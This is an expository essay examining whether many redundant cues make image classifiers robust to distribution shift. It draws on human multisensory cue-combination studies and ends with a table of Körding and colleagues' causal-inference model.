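# Whether combining many redundant cues makes learned models robust when conditions change

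## The argument from redundancy and the kinds of shift it must survive

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. In the training photographs labelled "cow", the animals have a characteristic outline and coat, and most of them are standing on grass. Any one of these cues would identify cows fairly well alone, so a classifier that had learned all of them would seem to have spares when one is missing, as grass is from a photograph of a cow on a beach.

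Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, did roughly this with a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For another seaside picture, the closest it came was "mammal". Three photographs prove little, and the service is years out of date, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that answer questions about images as still liable to rely on the background when evidence for the object itself is absent, ambiguous or contradicted.

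People rarely have trouble recognizing cows when conditions change. A standard explanation is that human perception works so well because it combines many imperfect cues to the same thing. If so, any learned model with many overlapping cues might be robust for the same reason.

### Cues

A cue is a measurable signal that carries information about a property of the world that the observer cannot observe directly. Psychologists have used the word for decades without agreeing on a precise definition, as Ernst and Bülthoff acknowledge in their 2004 review, *Merging the senses into a robust percept*. Cues are redundant when each carries information about the same property, so that one can partly stand in for another. For example, an observer can both see and hear where a bouncing ball lands (Scheller and Nardini, 2023, *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*).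 Cues are complementary when each supplies information the others lack. A person handling a small object, for instance, sees the front while their fingers mostly explore the back.

A spurious cue, such as grass for recognizing cows, predicts the label in training, but its link to the label can change elsewhere. An invariant cue keeps its link to the label across the environments under consideration, so whether a cue is invariant depends on which environments those are. A black-and-white coat may be a stable sign of a cow across the dairy farms of one region but a poor one where there are Highland cattle.

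It would be convenient if "redundant" and "spurious" sorted cues into separate boxes. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, show why they don't. Imagine an ideal dataset in which every animal appears on every background, and let $T$ be the most economical set of features that captures everything useful there for predicting the label. Let $T'$ be the features some model has learned. If knowing $T$ completely fixes $T'$, which in the notation of information theory is

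$$H_{\text{ideal}}(T' \mid T) = 0,$$

then whatever extra material $T'$ contains is merely redundant. If the quantity is above zero, $T'$ contains something spurious: knowing that a picture shows a horse does not settle whether the horse is on a racetrack or a beach.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if the training set differs from the ideal one only in which inputs occur, the same quantity computed on the training data is always zero for the most economical features for that set. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, for example, the label "cow" determines the background, so grass looks like one more redundant cue. This test therefore can't distinguish a cue that is really redundant from a coincidental one without data from elsewhere.

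A cue's reliability also differs from its ecological validity. Reliability is the inverse of the variance of the estimate a cue gives, $r = 1/\sigma^2$, so it measures noise, not systematic error. Ecological validity, as the psychologist Egon Brunswik used the term in his lens model of perception, is how well a cue predicts the property in a given environment. A classifier that relies on the ground could give the same answer for every slightly different photo of the beach cow, with hardly any variance, and be wrong each time.

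### Four changes under one name

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. "Robust" often means little more than "survives distribution shift", without specifying the shift. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) criticizes the literature for conflating robustness to ordinary image corruption, to adversarial attack and to new domains. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) propose that anyone who calls a model robust should name what is to stay stable, what is changing, over what range it changes, and how much variation is tolerable. For the cow classifier, the claim might be that accuracy changes by no more than five percentage points when the background varies across pastures, beaches and snow, with cartoons excluded.

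For the argument from redundancy, the useful distinctions are about what happens to the cues.

A cue can get noisier. At dusk, or when an animal is far off and running, its outline is still related to its species in the same way, but estimates based on the outline vary more. Beery and colleagues worked with camera traps, which are cameras in the wild that fire when something warm or moving passes. They list difficulties of this kind, such as bad light, motion blur, animals too small in the frame, and animals that blend into the vegetation. Some of the pictures are hard for human experts too.

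A cue can go missing, as when a bush hides an animal's body or an infrared camera records a night scene without coat colour. The classifier then has less information, though nothing in the picture is misleading, and it must decide from the remaining cues.

A cue's link to the label can weaken or reverse even when the picture is perfectly sharp. If cows and camels share one green paddock, grass no longer separates them. If the cows are on sand and the camels are on grass, grass now predicts "camel", and a classifier that relies on it would do better without seeing the ground. A reversed cue does more than remove information, because it adds evidence for the wrong answer, and the harm grows with the cue's weight. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) gives a sense of the size of such effects. The researchers used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes on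 20 kinds of background and tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, but some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points.

Finally, an adversary can move many cues at once. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. With the cow, the attacker uses the classifier's responses to work out which pattern of pixel changes will do the most damage, then adds that pattern too faintly for a person to notice. Edges, texture and colour can all shift a little, and all towards "camel", whereas the changes caused by bad weather are not chosen to mislead the classifier. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call adversarial examples perhaps the most extreme form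 of brittleness to shift. This puts them at the far end of a single scale, which hides the fact that somebody chose the change after looking at the model.

Real shifts rarely change only one cue, which makes their effects easy to misread. Wang, Lin and Chen (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs*, introduced CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs divided into animals on common backgrounds and animals on unusual ones. CLIP does worse on the unusual group. Reliance on the background may be one reason, but *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) points out that the animals in this group are often so camouflaged that people struggle to find them, so the outline is noisier too. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the gap remains when the background is greyed out and the picture is cropped to the animal. Agarwal and colleagues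 looked at which parts of the image drove each mistake. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the unusual group, but the share they could trace to the background was similar, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Most of the errors were confusions between similar-looking species, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah. A drop in accuracy after a change of background is therefore weak evidence, by itself, about which cue failed.

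### Average case and worst case

There is a separate question about how to keep score. Average-case robustness is a model's expected performance over a spread of changes. Worst-case robustness is its performance under the most damaging change within some limit. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) writes the average case as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

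where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, and $c$ a corruption such as fog or blur, drawn from a collection $C$. The worst case is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is an addition to the image whose size stays under a small budget $b$. Read literally, this formula has the attacker pick one $\delta$ for all images. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives the more demanding version, in which the attacker tailors the change to each image and the score averages the resulting losses:

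$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\right].$$

(Usage is not settled even here. *AgentHijack* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, uses "adversarial robustness" for how agents behave on illegal or privacy-leaking tasks, and takes an average over those tasks.)

The worst case can be a group of ordinary inputs, with no attacker involved. In the Waterbirds test, a program must tell water birds from land birds, and the pictures show both kinds of bird on both kinds of background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that CLIP, with no training on the task, gets 74.5% right on average and 51.3% on its worst combination of bird and background, which is about chance when there are two possible answers. Judged by its average alone, the model would seem mediocre but usable, yet it is close to useless for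 birds in the worst group.

There is some dispute about how distinct the average-case and worst-case scores are. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that research on corruption and research on attacks address essentially the same problem, because a model that still errs under random noise will also have errors close by for an attacker to find. On that view, nobody should expect a model to be robust in the worst case until it handles the average case well. The same paper, however, found that training against attacks made models significantly worse on fog and changes of contrast, so improving one score can lower the other. The distinction matters for redundancy because a spare cue can raise the average score without improving the worst case, if the spare cue is also wrong in that case.

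### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument from redundancy goes as follows.

1. Human perception is robust because it integrates redundant cues.
2. The data offer models many such cues.
3. Training makes models use them.
4. The cues do not all fail together.

Therefore, models that have many cues are robust.

Ernst and Bülthoff nearly extend the argument from people to machines. Combining sources is the key to robust perception, they write, because no information-processing system, "neither technical nor biological", can perceive accurately under all conditions. But they mostly measure a reduction in variance, which is protection against noise. The conclusion about models is usually meant to cover unfamiliar backgrounds, such as beaches, and deliberate attacks as well. "Robust" therefore has a broader meaning in the conclusion than at the start of the argument, and the premises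 have to justify that broader meaning.

The claim about human perception has long experimental support. *Learning new perceptual skills* summarizes the usual finding: adults weight each cue by its reliability and end up more precise than with either cue alone. Bortolotti, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensory integration*, use a classical definition that includes greater reliability. It would count against the claim if people were no more precise with two cues than with the better one. This could happen in any given experiment, because an observer who switches between cues, using one at a time, can produce answers that look like a weighted average without gaining any precision. Scheller and Nardini argue that the comparison most studies rely on can show a benefit where none exists. It would also count against the claim if people did gain precision but succeeded under changed conditions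 for another reason, such as noticing that one cue is inaccurate and ignoring it.

The data do seem to contain many cues. In *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025), models that learned to recognise the behaviour of wild apes from footage of the background alone scored at least 65% as well as models that saw the foreground, so evidently more than one cue predicts the label. But the premise also requires the cues to be redundant in the environments where the model will be used, which the training set can't establish. One way to test this would be to remove the strongest cue, train a new model on what remains, and test it in a new environment. If accuracy fell to chance, the remaining cues could not substitute for the strongest one there. The premise would also be weaker if a long list of cues were really one cue measured in several ways, such as the outline at five resolutions.

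The premise about training can fail in two opposite ways. A model might rely on whichever easy cue is good enough for the training set and ignore the rest, which is known as shortcut learning; Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of "grass" predicting "cow". Evidence for this would be a model whose answers barely change when someone covers the animal but change completely when someone replaces the field with a beach. Zhou and colleagues describe the other tendency, in which ordinary training indiscriminately fits every correlation it finds. The model then uses the animal's outline and coat, but also the grass and anything else that happened to accompany cows in the training set. Evidence that a model uses many cues would then support the premise as worded, but give little reassurance that the model would recognize a cow on a beach.

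The remaining premise is that the cues do not all fail together. If three cues each mislead on one picture in ten, independently of one another, all three mislead on one picture in a thousand. If all their failures have a single cause, all three mislead on one picture in ten, and the two extra cues don't help. A change that makes several cues wrong at the same time and in the same direction is a common-cause failure, and examples of it would count against the premise. The camera-trap results may include one. The classifier that Beery and colleagues trained on whole images got 19% wrong at sites it had trained on and 41% at new sites. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background, lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. So moving the camera seems to disturb the cues on the animal too, perhaps through lighting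 and viewing angle. But a crop always keeps a little of the scenery, and the comparison does not show which cues went wrong together. Finding that out would require a record of which cues misled on each picture.

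## How people combine redundant senses

Most of the evidence that people perceive well because they combine cues comes from laboratory tasks in which people judge one simple quantity using two senses at once. Researchers compare these judgments with the ones people would make if they averaged the two senses' estimates optimally.

### The weighted average

Suppose someone judges the height $s$ of a block by looking at it and feeling it. Vision gives an estimate $\hat s_V$ and touch gives an estimate $\hat s_T$. Assume that each is right on average, that their variances are $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$, and that their errors are independent, so an overestimate by eye says nothing about whether the hand is overestimating too. A weighted average of the two is

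$$\hat s = w\,\hat s_V + (1-w)\,\hat s_T.$$

Because the weights add up to one, this average is also right on average, whatever $w$ is. Its variance does depend on $w$:

$$\sigma^2 = w^2\sigma_V^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_T^2.$$

(Correlated errors would add another term, which comes up later with cues that fail together.) Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w\sigma_V^2 = (1-w)\sigma_T^2$, and therefore

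$$w = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2} = \frac{r_V}{r_V+r_T},$$

where $r = 1/\sigma^2$ is reliability. Each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. Putting this $w$ back into the variance gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_V + r_T.$$

So the reliabilities add. With these weights, a second cue never makes the estimate less reliable, and it helps most when the two cues are equally reliable, which reduces the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or about 29%. If the noise is also bell-shaped, this average is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the height that makes the two readings most probable. This is usually all that "optimal" means in this literature.

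### When the noise changes

Suppose visual estimates have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and touch estimates have one of 2 millimetres. Their reliabilities, or inverse variances, are 1 and 0.25, so vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.89 millimetres.

Now blur the person's vision until its standard deviation is 4. If the weights stay where they were, the combined standard deviation becomes

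$$\sqrt{0.8^2\times 4^2 + 0.2^2\times 2^2} \approx 3.2,$$

and the person would do better to shut their eyes, since touch alone still gives 2. If the weights follow the noise, they swap to 0.2 for vision and 0.8 for touch, and the combined standard deviation is 1.8. Integration helps under changed noise only if the weights change too. With the old weights, having two cues is worse than having one.

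The new weights needn't be exact, though. In the blurred case, any visual weight between 0 and 0.4 gives a better estimate than touch alone, so a person could give vision almost twice the weight they should and still benefit from looking.

### Seeing and feeling a ridge

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) is a long critique of claims that human perception is optimal. It still gives Ernst and Banks (2002) as a classic example of people combining cues as the formula prescribes, with weights that depend on each cue's noise.

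Ernst and Banks had four people judge the height of a virtual raised bar, which was 55 millimetres tall on average. Participants saw the bar in a mirror as a three-dimensional pattern of dots while feeling it through two motorized devices that pushed back against a hidden finger and thumb. To make vision less reliable, the experimenters scattered the dots in depth at random, over a range equal to 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the bar's 30-millimetre step from its background.

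Each person first used one sense at a time to judge which of two bars was taller. Their threshold was the difference in height at which they picked the taller bar 84% of the time. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so the formulas can use thresholds instead. The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the bar's height, or 4.7 millimetres. For vision it rose from 4% (2.2 millimetres) with no noise to 20% (11 millimetres) with the most noise, so vision went from about twice as good as touch to less than half as good.

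These figures determine how an ideal averager would combine the two senses, with no free parameters. As noise increases, the visual weight should fall from about 0.82 to 0.15. The combined threshold should be about 2.0 millimetres with no noise and 4.3 with the most noise, in each case slightly below the threshold of the better sense alone.

Ernst and Banks then had people look at and feel the bars at the same time. In one bar of each pair, the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres, and the height at which the other bar seemed equal showed how much weight people gave each sense. None of the four participants noticed the conflicts. Both the weights and the thresholds were close to the predictions. The noise level changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have set their weights during the one second they saw and felt each bar.

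Ernst and Banks suggested how the brain could give more weight to the less noisy sense without calculating the noise or the weights. In their proposal, each neuron in a population responds most to its own preferred height. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity across the population, and a noisy one produces a broad hump. If the brain multiplies the visual pattern by the one from touch, point by point, the result peaks nearer the sharper of the two.

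### Seeing and hearing a click

Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, did the same for location. Their observers saw blobs of light and heard clicks, and judged which of two presentations was further left. The ventriloquist effect is the illusion that a voice comes from the puppet's mouth, and researchers had generally explained it as vision capturing sound. Vision did dominate when the blobs were small and sharp, but when Alais and Burr blurred them across some 60 degrees, the click determined where people placed the event. At intermediate blurs, people placed it roughly halfway between the two. Such extreme blur was necessary partly because the clicks were unusually hard to locate. Alais and Burr estimated that about 10 degrees would be enough if the sounds were as easy to locate as they normally are.

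They also tested precision at the blur where the two senses were most nearly matched. Across six observers, thresholds with both senses were lower than the average of the single-sense thresholds by a factor of 1.425, against a prediction of 1.414. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the improvement over each person's better sense matters more and was smaller. That improvement was statistically significant for the group, but for at most two of the six people individually. At least one of the six was an author, and all had trained extensively on the sounds.

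### More precise and less accurate

Suppose, in the original example with clear vision, that a new pair of glasses makes everything look 3 millimetres too tall. Visual estimates vary no more than before, so vision's weight is still 0.8 and the combined standard deviation is still 0.89, and the spread of the person's judgments would not reveal the bias. But the combined estimate is now 2.4 millimetres too tall on average, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 2.6, compared with 2 for touch alone. The person would be more accurate using touch alone whenever the visual bias exceeds about 2.2 millimetres.

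Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, points out that the more reliable cue is not necessarily the less biased one, so integration can make estimates more precise but less accurate. The model assumes the cues are unbiased. Experimenters cannot observe a person's internal estimates, and they tend to attribute any bias they find to something else, such as a habit of responding one way.

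Bias can also distort the measured weights. Suppose an experimenter makes the felt bar 4 millimetres taller than the seen one. If touch has a weight of 0.2 and vision 0.8, the judged height should rise by 0.8 millimetres. But if the visual estimate is 1 millimetre too low, it lowers the judgment by the same amount, and the person appears to ignore touch completely.

### Would another strategy look the same?

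Someone with two cues might use only the better one, or switch between them, using each as often as its weight in a weighted average. Switching can produce the same average estimate as combining the cues, so the evidence for combining has to be that estimates are less noisy with both cues than with the better one alone.

The table gives the standard deviation that each strategy would produce in the running example, with touch fixed at 2.

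| Strategy | Vision 1 | Vision 2 | Vision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weights follow the noise | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| Average, weights stuck at 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.65 | 3.22 |
| Use the better sense only | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Switch between senses | 1.26 | 2.00 | 2.53 |

When one sense is twice as good as the other, averaging the two improves on the better sense by only about 11%, which is hard to detect with a few observers. The test is clearest when the senses are equally good. Scarfe points out that only one of the four noise levels Ernst and Banks used, 133%, comes close to this. At the other three, the combined threshold is visually indistinguishable from that of the better sense. Ernst and Banks report no statistics on the difference at 133% and do not explain what their error bars represent.

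Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, works through fourteen possible strategies and finds that their predicted sensitivity often differs surprisingly little. But he accepts that doing better with two cues than with the best single one is strong evidence that people are using both. Alais and Burr's group result meets that standard, subject to Scheller and Nardini's warning about such comparisons. Ernst and Banks tested whether people integrate vision and touch by the formula or whether vision simply dominates. Their results are strong evidence against fixed visual dominance, but they don't establish exactly what people do instead.

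Research published in 2026 has not settled how people combine redundant senses. In *Decoding self-motion*, Sun, Chen and Zeng (2026) review how people judge their own movement from vision and from the balance organs of the inner ear. People tend to rely more on whichever is more reliable, but the researchers stress that this does not identify the underlying process, because more than one kind of model predicts it. In a conference abstract, *Testing models of sensory cue integration with physiological measurements*, Scarfe, Horwood and Riddell (2026) examine how the eyes turn inward and refocus for targets at different distances, instead of relying on people's judgments. Responses to each cue alone predicted responses to several cues together well, more clearly for turning than for refocusing. This is tentative support for some form of integration, although the data are old and the eyes' reflexes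 may not follow the same rule as conscious judgments.

### How often people fall short

Rahnev and Denison's objection is broader. They collected many studies in which people departed from the formula. In some, people combined cues with the wrong weights. For example, Battaglia and colleagues found in 2003 that people locating sights and sounds treated vision as more reliable than it was. (Alais and Burr replied that the conflict between sight and sound in that experiment always ran in the same direction, which could have led people to recalibrate, but they couldn't say whether this or some other difference in design was responsible.) In other studies, two cues were no better than one, and sometimes worse. Rahnev and Denison suspect that such findings are underreported because researchers in this field usually expect to find optimality. They also note that the studies that fit the formula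 tend to involve trained observers, many trials, and cues that nearly agree.

Some of the failures appear only when a cue becomes very unreliable. People judging their direction of travel relied too much on balance when vision was poor, and people judging the order of events relied too much on hearing when hearing was poor. Rahnev and Denison suggest that a cue's reliability may be hard to estimate when it is very low, or when the cue is unfamiliar, like the slant of a surface felt with one finger. These failures are more worrying for the argument from redundancy than an average shortfall, because a change in conditions can make a cue much noisier than usual.

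Still, much of the behaviour classed as "suboptimal" would be good enough. Any departure from minimum variance is a failure under the formula, even when someone is trading a little precision for speed. Rahnev and Denison themselves want the field to stop asking whether people are optimal and to model what they actually do. The premise requires only that a second cue help more often than it hurts, and the blurred-vision example showed that roughly appropriate weights are enough for that. The studies in which two cues did no better than one are a more serious problem for the premise.

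### When the weaker cue wins

The averaging model also assumes that each cue provides its own estimate, and that the other cues affect only that estimate's weight. This assumption looks doubtful for depth perception. Three experiments by Aubuchon, Kemp and colleagues (2024), reported in *Weak overcomes strong in sensory integration*, showed that shading can override binocular disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes. Disparity is normally considered the most reliable cue to the shape of nearby objects, and shading a much weaker one. When observers judged the shape of a surface with a strong disparity signal, adding different patterns of shading changed the shape they saw. The measured reliability of shading could not explain this, and neither could two standard modifications of the model, in which one cue vetoes another or supplies information the other lacks.

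Chen and Tyler (2015), in *Shading Beats Binocular Disparity in Depth from Luminance Gradients*, had already offered a similar result as evidence against maximum-likelihood combination. *Luminance contrast provides metric depth information* argues in reply that disparity was a very weak cue in that kind of display, because the two eyes had only smooth bands of light and dark to compare. In another experiment, where the surface's texture made disparity more precise, people combined the two cues optimally. This is a fair answer to Chen and Tyler's result, but it doesn't obviously apply to that of Aubuchon and colleagues, who describe their disparity signal as strong.

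They suggest that shading becomes strong when it interacts with disparity. *Disparity and Shading Cues Cooperate for Surface Interpolation* offers some support for this. In that study, observers moved a dot until it seemed to lie on a surface, and their settings were much less consistent with shading alone than with disparity alone. But adding shading to disparity made the settings more precise, and the researchers say that combining separate estimates from each cue could not explain the improvement, even with optimal weights. So interaction between cues can help as well as harm. Measuring each cue alone, as nearly all these studies do, may not show what it will do when combined with others.

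### Depth without an average

Fulvio Domini, one of Aubuchon's co-authors, has spent years on an alternative called intrinsic constraint theory. Kemp, Cesanek and Domini (2022), in *Perceiving Depth from Texture and Disparity Cues*, set out a recent version. Each cue gives a depth signal proportional to the real depth $z$, with a slope $k$ that depends on how strong the cue is in that scene. A regular texture has a high $k$, for example, and shading on an overcast day has a low one. The visual system then treats the signals as the sides of a right-angled triangle (or its equivalent in more dimensions) and takes the length of the diagonal:

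$$\hat z = \sqrt{(k_1 z)^2 + (k_2 z)^2 + \dots}$$

The rule does not require any signal to be right on average, and it does not represent noise. It is meant to keep perceived depth sensitive to real depth and as stable as possible when lighting, materials and viewing distance vary.

Suppose a bump is 10 millimetres deep, and texture has a slope of 0.6 and disparity a slope of 0.8. The bump looks 6 millimetres deep from texture alone and 8 from disparity alone. A weighted average of the two would fall between 6 and 8, but the new rule gives 10. Kemp and colleagues found that surfaces did look deeper with both cues than with either alone, as the rule predicts. They also found that cues showing the screen is flat made no measurable difference to perceived depth. This is evidence against one defence of averaging, which holds that these flatness cues lower the depth estimate more when only one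 other cue opposes them.

What about the lower thresholds, the best evidence for averaging? Suppose a person can tell two surfaces apart when their perceived depths differ by some fixed amount $d$. With slope $k$, the real difference needed is $T = d/k$. Under the new rule the combined slope satisfies $k^2 = k_1^2 + k_2^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{1}{T^2} = \frac{1}{T_1^2} + \frac{1}{T_2^2}.$$

Averaging gives the same equation, because thresholds are used as a proxy for standard deviations. On this account, people discriminate depth better with two cues because depth looks more pronounced, and their estimates may be just as noisy as with one. If so, the drop in thresholds doesn't show that people average the cues to reduce noise.

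The theory is about three-dimensional shape, so it doesn't refute the experiments on sight and sound. In the theory, redundancy still helps keep perceived depth stable when the scene changes. If clouds or an irregular surface weaken one cue, that cue contributes less, with no need to adjust any weights. In the example, losing texture entirely makes the bump look 8 millimetres deep instead of 10. Kemp and colleagues can explain this stability without assuming that people track how reliable any cue is.

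### Senses that disagree from the start

Children under about ten usually gain no precision from a second cue. Negen, Slater and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults* that this is because children's cues are misaligned, so the same surface looks more slanted by one cue than by another even when the cues physically agree. They had 95 children aged seven to ten judge slant from disparity and texture. As a group, the children did no better with both cues than with the best single one. Only those whose cues were better aligned than the median gained precision, and age didn't explain the difference. Misalignment and age together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much children gained.

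The researchers then tried to change the bias in 39 adults who were locating a hidden cartoon dog by sight and sound. Training with feedback on each sense separately reduced the average misalignment from 2.7 to 2.1 degrees. People afterwards gained more from having both senses together, though still less than the optimum, but practice might explain this. A preregistered test found no significant link between misalignment and this gain at the level of individuals, beyond the general improvement ($p = 0.41$). A later analysis of the data from before training did find that people combined cues less where their senses were more misaligned. The researchers call their evidence strong but preliminary, though the evidence from adults seems preliminary rather than strong.

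Alais and Burr (2019) also give calibration a central place in a later chapter. They describe a period in which the senses must first tune one another, and combining them isn't useful until that is complete. After that, they write, maximum-likelihood integration is an excellent model. This would reconcile many of the failures with the successes, but it also means that redundant cues help only once something has aligned them, which averaging doesn't do. Refusing to combine misaligned cues isn't necessarily a defect. In the example of the new glasses, it would be the better policy once the bias passed 2.2 millimetres, provided the person then relied on touch.

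### How much of the premise survives

Adults with familiar, well-aligned senses usually make less noisy judgments from two cues than from one, and they shift towards the better cue as conditions change, often within a second. This holds despite the failures that Rahnev and Denison collected and the doubts about the exact rule for combining cues. For depth, though, researchers disagree about whether combining cues reduces noise.

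But averaging contributes only a small part of this robustness in the blurred-vision example. Updating the weights cuts the error from 3.2 to 1.8, while ignoring vision altogether would cut it to 2. Most of the protection comes from having touch available and relying on it when vision is blurred. A system with many cues would not get this protection if it couldn't tell which ones had become noisy.

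These experiments were hardly designed to test whether combining senses also protects against bias. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, the largest conflict between the senses was 6 millimetres on a 55-millimetre bar, small enough that nobody noticed. They warned that with larger conflicts people might start to discount one of the senses, which would be a different ability from averaging them.

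## What people do when cues disagree

If the new glasses in the earlier example made a block look 30 millimetres too tall instead of 3, averaging would still give vision a weight of 0.8, and the person would judge the block 24 millimetres too tall, as consistently as before. Ordinary noise would make sight and touch differ by more than 5 millimetres only about one time in forty, so a difference of 30 is a clear sign that something is wrong. A weighted average makes no use of that difference, because its weights depend only on noise.

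### Making a discrepant cue count for less

In *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) argued that a cue should lose influence when it differs too much from the others. They borrowed the idea from robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few extreme observations barely affect. The trimmed mean, for example, drops the most extreme 5% of observations before averaging. If the noise is bell-shaped, the trimmed mean varies slightly more than the ordinary mean, and Landy and colleagues compare this extra variability to an insurance premium.

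They also proposed a test in which the experimenter makes one cue more and more discrepant and plots how far it moves the person's judgment. If the person simply averages the cues, the plot is a straight line, because doubling the discrepancy doubles the effect. For a robust observer, the plot starts out the same way but then bends back towards zero.

This describes how a robust observer should behave, but not how to build one. Knill (2007), in *Robust cue integration*, points out that trimming outliers needs many observations, whereas vision has perhaps two to six cues, and when only two disagree, neither can be identified as the outlier. Knill's solution starts from the reason a cue goes wrong.

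When people see an ellipse, they tend to take it for a circle seen at a slant. If it is a circle, its shape fixes the slant quite precisely. If it is really an ellipse, its shape says much less. Knill's observer allows for both:

$$p(I\mid S)=\pi_{\text{circle}}\,p(I\mid S,\text{circle})+\pi_{\text{ellipse}}\,p(I\mid S,\text{ellipse}),$$

where $I$ is the shape in the image, $S$ is the slant, and each $\pi$ is the proportion of such figures in the world. As a function of slant, this has a sharp peak with long, low tails. If binocular disparity indicates a slant near the peak, the observer more or less averages the two cues. If disparity indicates a slant far out in the tails, the best explanation is that the figure isn't a circle, and its shape then has little influence. Nobody has to decide separately when to start discounting.

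Knill tested this on sixteen students, who adjusted a line until it looked perpendicular to a slanted ellipse. In one condition, disparity indicated a slant of 35 degrees, while the shape, taken as a circle, indicated about 61. The students gave the shape a weight of 0.15, which puts the judged slant at about 39 degrees. In a second experiment, disparity indicated a steeper slant, so nearly the same shape in the image conflicted with it much less, and the shape's weight was 0.41. Noise in measuring the shape can't explain the difference, because the shapes were nearly identical. Disparity is if anything more reliable at the steeper slant, which would lower the shape's weight.

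People discounted the shape, but the weight they gave it never fell to zero. The model fitted both experiments well, but its estimate of the share of non-circular figures in the world was 12% in one and 4% in the other.

Knill's observer is protected specifically against unusual shapes. The model assumes that disparity is noisy but never seriously wrong, so the observer relies on disparity when the cues conflict strongly. If disparity were the faulty cue, the observer would discard the good one.

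### One source or two

Cues can also disagree because they come from different sources. A rustle and a moving branch might come from one bird, or the wind might have moved the branch. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, model an observer who estimates how likely a sight and a sound are to share a source before deciding how far to combine them.

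The observer starts with a prior probability $p_c$ that the two share a source. Next comes the question of how well each possibility explains the measured positions, $x_V$ for the sight and $x_A$ for the sound. If there is one source at position $s$, both measurements are noisy readings of $s$, and their likelihood is

$$L_1=\int p(x_V\mid s)\,p(x_A\mid s)\,p(s)\,ds.$$

If there are two sources, each measurement is a noisy reading of its own position:

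$$L_2=\int p(x_V\mid s_V)\,p(s_V)\,ds_V\int p(x_A\mid s_A)\,p(s_A)\,ds_A.$$

All of these distributions are bell curves, and $p(s)$ has its peak straight ahead, where people tend to place things. With one source, only noise can push the measurements apart, so $L_1$ falls quickly as the gap grows. With two sources a gap is unremarkable, and $L_2$ falls more slowly. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a single source:

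$$P_1=\frac{p_c L_1}{p_c L_1+(1-p_c)L_2}.$$

Finally, the observer works out where the sound would be in each case. With one source, the answer $\hat s_1$ is the inverse-variance average of sight, sound and the expectation that things are straight ahead. With two, $\hat s_2$ leaves out the sight. The final estimate averages over both cases:

$$\hat s_A=P_1\,\hat s_1+(1-P_1)\,\hat s_2.$$

For the people Körding and colleagues tested, the fitted standard deviations averaged 2.14 degrees for vision, 9.2 for hearing and 12.3 for the spread of expected positions. The prior probability of a common source averaged 0.28.

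Suppose such a person hears a sound straight ahead and sees a flash 5 degrees to the right. These measurements are 1.426 times as probable with one source as with two. The prior odds of one source are 0.28/0.72, or 0.389, so the new odds are 0.555, which is a probability of 0.357. The best estimate of the sound's location is 4.61 degrees to the right if there is one source, because vision dominates, and straight ahead if there are two. Weighting these locations by their probabilities gives a final estimate of $0.357\times4.61$, or about 1.6 degrees to the right.

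When the flash is 20 degrees to the right, the measurements are about five times as probable with two sources as with one, and the probability of a single source drops to 0.071. Always combining the two cues would shift the estimated location of the sound by 18.4 degrees, but the observer shifts it by only 1.3, less than when the conflict was smaller. The table shows the shifts for these gaps and two others.

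| Gap between flash and sound | Probability of one source | Shift if always combined | Shift with causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 4.6° | 1.6° |
| 10° | 27% | 9.2° | 2.5° |
| 20° | 7% | 18.4° | 1.3° |
| 30° | 0.5% | 27.7° | 0.1° |

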